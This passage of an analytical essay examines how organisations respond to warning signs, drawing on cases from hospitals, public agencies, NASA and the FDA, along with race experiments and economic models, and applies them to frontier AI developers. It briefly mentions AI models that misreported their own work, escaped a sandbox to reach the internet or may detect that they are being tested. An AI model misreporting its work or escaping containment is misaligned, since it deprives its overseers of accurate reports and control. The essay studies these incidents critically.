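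An organisation will run out of replacements if enough staff resign at once. Bengio's appeal is therefore stronger as advice to several hundred people than to one, but each of them has to guess what the others will do. A lone resignation works mainly through publicity. Coxon's probably had some effect, because within days Amodei published his essay on pacing, which promised access for outside evaluators, although he may well have been writing it already. The effect of such resignations is likely to fade with repetition. Robinson began his own essay by admitting that resigning from OpenAI had become something of a cliché.

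The best answer to Bengio is that someone inside has to run the tests, because outsiders may get only a few days with a model. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1. If everyone like them had left in the spring, OpenAI might well have built the same model and released it in October.

This defence covers a tester whose objections change decisions, but not one whose reports go unread, and it does little for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose main product was a more capable model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, which would help staff tell which position they are in. Few employees could find that number today, but most could count the decisions that changed after their own objections. A safety researcher who has objected six times in two years without changing anything should probably take Bengio's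 advice.

Staff who leave a developer can still work on testing. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR because he thinks nobody will find the political will to restrain AI development while only the companies can see what is happening inside them. He now has less access and no direct influence over launches, but he is free to publish. How worthwhile the move is depends on whether the developers keep their promise to let evaluators in.

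## Evidence from hospitals, public agencies and older high-risk industries

Frontier developers have only a few years' experience of acting on evaluations, and they keep much of it private. Hospitals have spent longer using software to predict which patients will get worse, and some have published what happened after a model did badly in a test. Hospitals get most of these models from suppliers, so they have less pride and money invested in them than a developer has in its own model.

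### A sepsis model that stayed in use

By 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patients' electronic records. Of those hospitals, 82% reported checking at least some of their models for accuracy, but only 71% checked all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. Hospitals that build their own models test them locally more often than hospitals that rely on a supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. These figures don't show what hospitals did about the results.

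The best-documented bad result is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic reported 76–83% in its own fact sheet.

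Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, so the share of alerts that were right was

$$\frac{2552 - 1709}{6971} = \frac{843}{6971} \approx 12\%$$

Doctors had already started treating most of those 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the model raised 38 alerts for each patient it might have helped.

It isn't obvious that a hospital should switch such a model off. If staff spend ten minutes on each alert, 38 alerts take a little over six hours, which could be worth spending for a chance to save a life. But people who see seven false alarms for every real one tend to stop checking. A hospital elsewhere might also doubt that Michigan's result applied to its own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of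 the model gave scores from 47%, worse than guessing, to 83%. That range was a reason to test the model locally rather than assume it worked.

Epic released a replacement in August 2022. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper probably didn't prompt the new version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the replacement at four health systems and found that it performed better than the original at every site. When it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the original.

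All four systems kept using the original model for live alerts despite the bad result, and stopped only when they switched to a better one. Michigan, one of the four, switched in about November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their criticism. In August 2025 over 100 organisations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

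Money may have helped keep Epic's sepsis model in use. In 2021, reporters at STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting predictive algorithms and making other upgrades, whereas some industries pay bonuses for safety. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis model, and cited hospitals where deaths had fallen after they adopted Epic's. So the payments encouraged hospitals to use a sepsis model, but not necessarily a bad one.

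For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other specialists about AI monitoring in hospitals. Nearly all of them knew that models get worse as patients and equipment change, but hardly any had a system for detecting this. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher thought the data looked odd. Machine-learning researchers didn't consider monitoring their job, IT departments had no time for it, and doctors lacked the expertise. Several people said their institutions were afraid of being "left behind".

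Owens and colleagues add that a hospital may prefer not to measure harm, since it is harder to blame for harm it never measured. This is plausible, but it rests more on sociological theory than on anything the interviewees admitted about themselves. Frontier developers have named officers and whole teams for testing, so a lack of clear responsibility for it is less of a problem there, but the fear of falling behind readily applies to them too.

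### What federal agencies did with a deadline

Unlike most hospitals, American federal agencies had a written rule with a deadline. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public, or stop using it. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and a way for people to appeal. An agency can waive a practice if following it would seriously impede critical operations.

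The deadline was 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters learned after contacting 28 agencies that month:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact system complied and that it had paused or ended any system that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on 90 deployed high-impact systems; retired four or moved them back to an earlier stage |
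| NASA | Said its one system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two systems |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact system did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems; waived independent review for another system |
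| General Services Administration | Ended nothing; its inventory did not rate systems by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

Nobody has published a total for compliance, and one can't be calculated from these entries, but they show several ways of satisfying a rule like this. Veterans Affairs and the State Department together took five systems out of use or moved them back a stage. Two agencies changed the label on three others. Relabelling can be a legitimate correction. The Energy Department's two systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and calling them high-impact may have been the original mistake. But the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether the label applies. A frontier developer has the same conflict of interest when it decides whether its own model has crossed a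 threshold.

Five departments had not publicly shown that they had either met the requirements or stopped using the AI in question. One of them, Homeland Security, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs taken by its agents. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration. FedScoop mentions no penalty for departments that missed the deadline.

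The rule did make some agencies review their systems and publish what they found, and the four changes at Veterans Affairs might not have happened without it. It is unknown whether poor test results led to those changes. The evidence may also disappear, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an agency to list a retired system in only one later inventory.

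### Amsterdam gives up

Amsterdam went further than any of these agencies and cancelled a system it had spent years trying to make fair. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It aimed for fewer investigations with a higher share justified, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better decisions than its caseworkers made.

The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model failed an early test because it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The city reweighted past cases in the training data, which removed most of that gap, and then tried the model on real applicants for about three months in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and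 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly went up, and the model was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The city could have defended the model by measuring bias differently. In one set of results for the first version, the model flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants, of whom 39.60% had done nothing to deserve it. It flagged 53.04% of the others, of whom 33.33% had done nothing. The share of each whole group that it flagged wrongly is therefore

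$$0.3458 \times 0.3960 \approx 13.7\% \qquad 0.5304 \times 0.3333 \approx 17.7\%$$

Amsterdam's model was unfair to foreigners when judged by the share of each whole group that it wrongly flagged. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about the Dutch. When two groups differ in the share of their applications that deserve investigation, no realistic model can be equal on every such measure. Amsterdam chose the first measure because the harm comes from needless investigations, and kept to it when the pilot results were unwelcome. An organisation that chooses its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it passes.

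The city also had reasons other than bias to stop. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, political pressure had been growing, a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project, and a Dutch scandal over wrongly accused families had already brought down a government. The model also didn't work very well. The city could still have tried raising the score needed for a flag, which would probably have reduced the number of investigations. But it still had its caseworkers and lost little except the hundreds of thousands of euros it had already spent. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, records that the model went out of use in September 2023, though Lighthouse Reports dates the final decision to autumn 2024.

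Another Dutch body, the agency that houses asylum seekers, piloted an algorithm despite a warning. The algorithm, GeoMatch, was meant to decide where in the country refugees should live, and a risk report said that some of its variables plainly reflected ethnicity. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes the report's warning of "a high risk of discrimination". The agency had a prediction of bias, which is easier to dispute than Amsterdam's measurements of bias on real applicants.

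### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, collected cases like Amsterdam's from a public database of AI incidents and from practitioners. The database contained 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had already been in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions to abandon a system, complaints from outside to about half, and legal concerns to about 40%. Twenty-eight practitioners described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, many before deployment, and five that their organisations had continued although the respondent thought they should stop.

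The practitioners gave much more mundane reasons. Technical difficulties such as poor data or weak performance figured in 11 of the 12 abandoned projects, and ethical concerns in only three. Much of the difference must come from the sources, since one is a database of scandals. Even so, it suggests that ethical objections mostly stop projects after the public has found out about them, and that before then projects are usually abandoned because they are failing.

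Chappidi and Singh group several causes under "organisational dynamics", including changed priorities, a poor fit with the company's strategy and a lack of support from senior managers. Their table of cases lists such causes for eight of the 12 abandoned projects and only one of the five that continued. With so few cases, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Still, it makes sense that a worrying result would be more likely to end a project that had already lost its sponsor. In one of the projects that continued, a practitioner warned that a system for reading leases might invent details, but the client preferred to have AI first. Most respondents said that their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to stop.

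Organisations can also find it more comfortable to give cost than ethics as a reason for stopping a project. Stanford researchers took down the public version of Alpaca, a language model, after critics complained that it spread misinformation, and the university mentioned the cost of running it in its statement. Stopping isn't always final. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but later tested them in Pittsburgh, and several practitioners expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects once they had more time or staff.

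These cases are hard to apply to frontier developers because the organisations mostly stopped when a system worked badly, which also gave them a business reason to stop. Tests for dangerous capabilities often identify abilities that make a model more valuable. For example, customers will pay for a model that can find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work, resembles the ordinary cases. Its delay of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which was too good at hacking, has hardly any parallel in Chappidi and Singh's collection and is better evidence that a company can hold back a valuable model.

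### How NASA came to accept the warnings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through it. NASA had known about damage to these rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying records and interviews to find out why the shuttle kept flying with damaged O-rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she attributes it to a gradual process she calls the normalisation of deviance. The original design allowed for no damage to the rings. When engineers found some, they investigated, worked out a cause, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted.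 Each step was reasonable given the one before, and people mostly followed the procedures. Vaughan therefore rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to show that it was unsafe.

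They had the data to make a better case. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%$$

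Choosing the dividing line afterwards makes this figure look more impressive than it should, but the pattern is strong. People had missed it partly because they looked at the damaged flights without comparing them with the undamaged ones. The engineers' worry was sound, but they hadn't quantified it. The OpenAI testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off were in the same position.

Critics think Vaughan lets the managers off too lightly, given how hard they pushed that evening. That criticism is compatible with her main point, that an organisation can drift far from its safety standards without anybody deciding to be reckless. The laboratory studies in the next section test one cause of this drift, the tendency to find near misses reassuring.

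AI developers risk the same drift whenever they judge a new model against the last one. Suppose a measure of dishonesty rises by 5% with each new model, and staff call each one "about as good" as its predecessor. After ten such increases, the measure is $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times its original level, though nobody approved a 63% increase. The remedy is to keep comparing models with the original limit and to require someone outside the team to approve any change to it. Anthropic rewrote a threshold in public, which is at least more visible than NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage.

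In other respects, NASA's task was easier. It recovered the boosters after most flights and could measure the damage on hardware that barely changed, whereas a new AI model may behave differently from the old one and may detect that it is being tested. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle. Competition also matters more in AI, because NASA was under pressure from its own timetable but not from a rival about to launch a shuttle.

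### Why doctors do not follow guidelines

Some warnings fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana and colleagues (1999) reviewed 76 studies and arranged the obstacles in the order a doctor would meet them. She has to know that the guideline exists and what it says, agree with it, believe that she can carry it out, and expect it to help the patient. Then she has to break an old habit. Even then, she may lack time or equipment, or the patient may refuse.

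The review can't rank the causes, although it is sometimes read that way. Of the 120 surveys it drew on, 46 asked about awareness and only eight asked whether doctors expected the advice to work, but these counts reflect what researchers thought to ask. Most of the surveys looked at just one kind of obstacle, so they provided little basis for comparing different kinds.

The early obstacles matter little for the people who decide on launches at a frontier developer, since they may have helped write the safety framework. They matter more among the thousands of staff who are supposed to follow it, as when an Anthropic employee left agents running unmonitored. The obstacle that carries over best to AI developers is doubt that following the rule will help. A doctor who thinks a treatment is useless won't prescribe it, and an executive who thinks rivals will release the same model next month won't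 see much use in waiting. Training courses and reminders do nothing to change that belief, but evidence that rivals are also waiting might.

The comparison between doctors and AI developers does not extend to motive. A doctor usually gains little by ignoring a guideline, while a developer may gain billions of dollars by ignoring its framework. The doctor may also be right, because guidelines are written for typical patients and hers may not be typical.

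### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) money to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for deciding on new drugs. Approvals then bunched up in the last weeks before those dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning, compared with drugs approved at other times.

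Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the rate for the last-minute ones would be about 10%, but any rate from under 3% to 36% would fit the data. FDA staff replied that Carpenter's team had misclassified some drugs and that the link was not statistically significant in the FDA's own figures. Carpenter's team corrected errors but stood by the main finding. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

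Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and be more dangerous, in which case the deadline wouldn't be the cause of the safety problems. The comparison group partly addresses this because it included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably no easier to judge, but it also included quick, easy approvals. I think the link between deadlines and safety problems is probably real, but the figure of 5.5 shouldn't be applied to anything else.

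Outside testers who get days with a model instead of weeks are in a similar position to those reviewers. If they still have doubts when time runs out, someone has to decide whether to launch anyway, and a fixed date pushes people towards launching. However, an AI company usually sets its own launch date, so it can move the date without breaking an agreement with Congress.

If FDA reviewers are still unsure about a drug when the deadline arrives, they can also refuse approval and keep it off the market, whereas outside testers of AI models cannot block a release.

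## Experiments on racing and near misses

Carpenter's team could not prove that deadlines made drug approvals less safe, because nobody had assigned deadlines to drugs at random. Experiments can avoid this problem by putting similar people into situations that differ in one respect, so a difference in what people then do probably comes from that one thing. No company will let a researcher decide at random whether it has a rival, so the experiments here use games and imagined cases, which are less realistic.

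### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development, then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

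Players earned units worth 2 pence each. In each round, each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore paid 1.4 units more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. At the end, the player with more steps won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

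Take two players in the 60% version who have both chosen Safe for five rounds. Each has five steps and 5 units. In round six, one of them chooses Unsafe and the other Safe. She gets 2.4 units and moves to 6.5 steps, while he gets 0.6 and moves to 6. The race then ends, and she wins by half a step. She chose Unsafe in one round out of six, so her risk of a setback is 10%, and her expected earnings are

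$$0.9 \times (5 + 2.4 + 100) \approx 96.7 \text{ units}$$

or £1.93. If she had chosen Safe again, they would have tied and she would have had a certain 56 units, or £1.12. Her rival goes home with 5.6 units, which is 11 pence. One small risk at the right moment pays very well.

Taking it all the time does not, if the rival does the same. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe tie as well, but each of them faces the full risk:

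| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Expected units each, both always Safe | Expected units each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would be. Before the race, each player had also picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These picks did not predict how players raced, although the researchers had expected taste for risk to affect how often players chose Unsafe.

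Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, but this is weak evidence that they responded to the risk. The researchers added that version after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in the regressions, which adjust for nationality and allow for paired players influencing each other.

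### Copying a rival, and falling behind

Players seem to have responded more to each other than to the stated risk. If a player had just chosen Safe, her odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when her rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to switch or stay, that would raise the probability of switching from 50% to about 65%.

This result comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han devised after their predictions had failed. Their planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, gives a lower ratio of 1.33. That would take the same person from 50% to 57%, and it just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The lower figure may be too low, because two players who provoke each other early on will look like an aggressive pair throughout. The same data allow a cleaner test. The computer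 matched players at random, so a rival's *first* move can't depend on the character of the person facing it. Comparing people's second-round choices after a rival opened with Safe or Unsafe would therefore isolate the effect of the rival's conduct.

The title's claim about falling behind has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was one step behind had about 1.34 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as one who was level. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Falling behind could still have a real effect that these figures obscure, because aggressive players tend to get ahead.

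Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with fear. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe for the rest of the race and collect the extra 1.4 units each round without risk. A real developer in third place would still face risk, because its model can do just as much harm as the leader's.

People who chose Unsafe in round one had about 1.34 times the odds of choosing it later, though this association also becomes borderline once the analysis includes the rival's moves and the state of the race. Fernández Domingos and Han call it early momentum. The pattern could equally reflect differences in how aggressively people play this sort of game, which a coin-flip gamble does not measure.

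For AI policy, the biggest gap is that every player had a rival. Without a group that played alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra 1.4 units a round. Fernández Domingos and Han review older contest experiments that help fill this gap. These found that people often take more risk when they are otherwise unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize, though the effect varied with the rules and the people.

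If players do copy each other, restraint can spread as well as recklessness, but only where rivals can see it. The players saw every choice their rival made, whereas AI companies see each other's launches but hardly any of the tests their rivals skip. OpenAI and Anthropic have put the same kind of copying in writing, by publishing exceptions that let them relax their safeguards when a competitor does.

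### Lucky escapes

A player who suffered a setback in the race game lost everything, so a setback was clearly bad news. A near miss is easier to misread. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspected that managers would count such events as successes.

In the first study, participants including NASA employees, NASA contractors and students rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, but gave the manager who failed clearly different ratings. An organisation that judges people this way will keep trusting managers whose risky decisions succeeded by luck.

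The other studies tested how knowing about near misses affects people's choices. Screenshots published by Dillon and Tinsley show that everyone read the same data on past failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph describing near misses. In another version, students operated a vehicle day by day, using estimates of how badly its wheels might be damaged, and earned payoffs. People who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. Because the two groups differed only in that information, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the race game.

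Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after reading about near misses without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely. They considered whether people might be sensibly inferring that something that keeps nearly failing but never does is sturdier than it looked, but this explanation did not fit well. A board could therefore keep the same probability of failure in its risk report and still become more willing to take risks.

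Gambling is a cleaner test of how people react to near misses, because a near miss on a wheel is no evidence that the next spin is safer. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports two experiments, with 51 and 104 participants, in which people whose spin ended close to a heavy penalty rated themselves luckier afterwards.

Later studies also found the near-miss effect with hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less willing to insure against flooding. This held for both the general public and people with a special interest in risk. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who read about an earlier storm that had done no harm took fewer precautions than people who read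 nothing. Reading about the near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their risk tolerance.

In the same experiment, however, people did not become less cautious if the description of the near miss included a vivid bad consequence. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used this difference to explain why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the two kinds "resilient" and "vulnerable". People see a resilient near miss as a disaster they avoided and a vulnerable one as a disaster that almost happened, and the same event can be either, depending on who describes it.

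That may explain why drivers seem to behave differently from the people in these studies. Shum and Xin (2022), in *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, used observational data from a phone app and found that drivers became more cautious after a near accident, cutting their use of highways by about 43%. Those drivers had been through something frightening, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's participants had read a paragraph. Executives who decide on a launch are more like the participants, because they usually learn about an incident from a few lines in a report, and the writer has already chosen whether to describe it as a disaster that almost happened.

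Most of the supporting experiments come from Dillon, Tinsley and their co-authors, so independent work is valuable. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, ran four studies and found that people judge a manager who had a near miss more kindly when thinking about concrete details than when thinking abstractly. He argues that details distract people from the base rate, or how often such things go wrong in general. But Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, report a test across many laboratories that gave little support to construal level theory, which his explanation relies on. This is a reason to doubt Kirshner's explanation, but not the near-miss effect itself.

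### Counting an escape as a success

A numerical example illustrates the mistake. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its training sandbox is badly built. A model escapes from a badly built sandbox in 20% of training runs and from a well-built one in 2%. One escape in ten does serious harm. A model then escapes and does no harm.

If managers record only that the run ended without an accident, they will feel slightly reassured. Even a bad sandbox gets through 98% of runs without an accident, so the chance that theirs is bad falls from 10% to 9.8%. If they record that the model got out, the chance becomes

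$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.02} \approx 53\%$$

The escape should have made managers five times as worried. The lack of harm doesn't change this figure, because an escape is equally likely to be harmless whichever sandbox it came from.

When OpenAI's agent reached the internet in September 2026, the company treated the incident as a warning, even though no damage followed, and halted its most capable models. The Hugging Face breach was still recent, which must have made the danger easier to imagine. NASA, by contrast, had been reassured when earlier shuttle flights with loose foam ended safely. In 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* recounts that luck had kept foam from destroying a shuttle on the earlier flights, and that the accident investigators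 blamed NASA's safety climate for its failure to see those flights as near misses.

### From games to boardrooms

The near-miss results are more likely than the racing results to apply to companies. NASA staff and people with an interest in risk made much the same mistake as everyone else, so expertise does not seem to prevent it. The size of the effect in a company is unknown, because a board can ask for a second opinion, which participants reading a paragraph could not do.

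Individuals made the decisions in these studies, whereas boards and safety committees decide as groups. Dillon asks which memory would have more influence if some members of a group had lived through a resilient near miss and others through a vulnerable one, and leaves the question to future research. One frightened member might make a committee more careful than its average member would be, or the others might outvote her.

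The race game is further from a real launch. Its players were 28 on average, 44% of them were South African, and each earned £2 plus a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes. The small stakes don't make the result worthless, since people often take games seriously for their own sake and £5 probably mattered to some players. A bigger problem is that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers, which might make people more or less careful than these players, depending on how much they care about others.

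The players also knew their exact risk from the start, so they didn't have to decide whether an ambiguous test result was real, which is much of the difficulty for a frontier developer. An experiment closer to that problem would randomly give some teams of experienced managers a worrying test result halfway through a project, and separately vary whether a rival was about to launch. If the warning delayed most teams without a rival but few teams with one, competition would be the cause of the difference.

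## Economic models of racing and restraint

That experiment would show whether competition makes managers ignore a warning. Economic models can show why competition might have that effect even on managers who believe the warning and calculate correctly. A firm that slows down bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk. That benefit may be small if the rivals don't slow down too.

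Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an influential early model in 2016. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A team's choice depends heavily on "enmity", or how much it minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also uses this idea. Suppose a careful team has a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of causing disaster if it wins. It knows that cutting corners would raise its chance of winning to 70% but double that risk to 20%. Its rival's risk is 10% either way. If the team places no value on a rival's safe win, cutting corners raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.56. If it values a rival's safe win at 80% of its own, cutting corners would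 lower its payoff from 0.81 to 0.78, so it stays careful.

### A prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

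In the model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms still race. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose winning safely is worth $100 billion, each firm counts a catastrophe as a $300 billion loss whoever causes it, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. The value of winning is

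$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20$$

or a loss of $20 billion. A firm with no rivals would stop. If an equally strong rival is going to build AGI regardless, however, a firm that drops out still faces the 30% risk and has no chance of the prize, so it expects to lose $90 billion. By racing, it has an even chance of being the winner or the loser and expects to lose $55 billion. It therefore races towards something that it would pay to prevent.

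In this example, the firm should drop out only if doing so would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to about 18% or lower. To justify dropping out, the firm therefore needs evidence that its own withdrawal would make the world much safer, as well as evidence that AGI is dangerous.

This would explain why some chief executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that they may want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep up. The model also suggests that a firm that convincingly commits to caution can get its rivals to slow down. Limiting resources such as computing power has mixed effects. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when few firms compete they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety.

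### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

Most warnings concern a particular product, and more testing could often resolve them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when two firms would release such a product. Each can release now, which reveals whether the product is safe, or spend a period testing it first. A firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

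Take a case in which the test is perfect and the two products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. There is a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns $1 billion per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $1 billion. If both firms release, they split the profit or the loss. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these expected profits, in millions of dollars:

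| What the firms do | If the first firm keeps 75% of the market | If the first firm keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 225 each | 225 each |
| Both release now | 175 each | 175 each |
| One releases, one tests | 238 for the first, 113 for the second | 215 for the first, 135 for the second |

When the first firm to release keeps 75%, releasing now pays better whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore release a product that is probably unsafe, although each would earn $50 million more if both waited for a test that would show whether it is safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

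At 70%, a firm gains from releasing only if its rival releases too. Two firms will therefore both test if they trust each other to do so, and otherwise both release. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Reassuring each firm that its rival will test would be enough to stop this race, but a prisoner's dilemma needs a different remedy because a reassured firm would still release.

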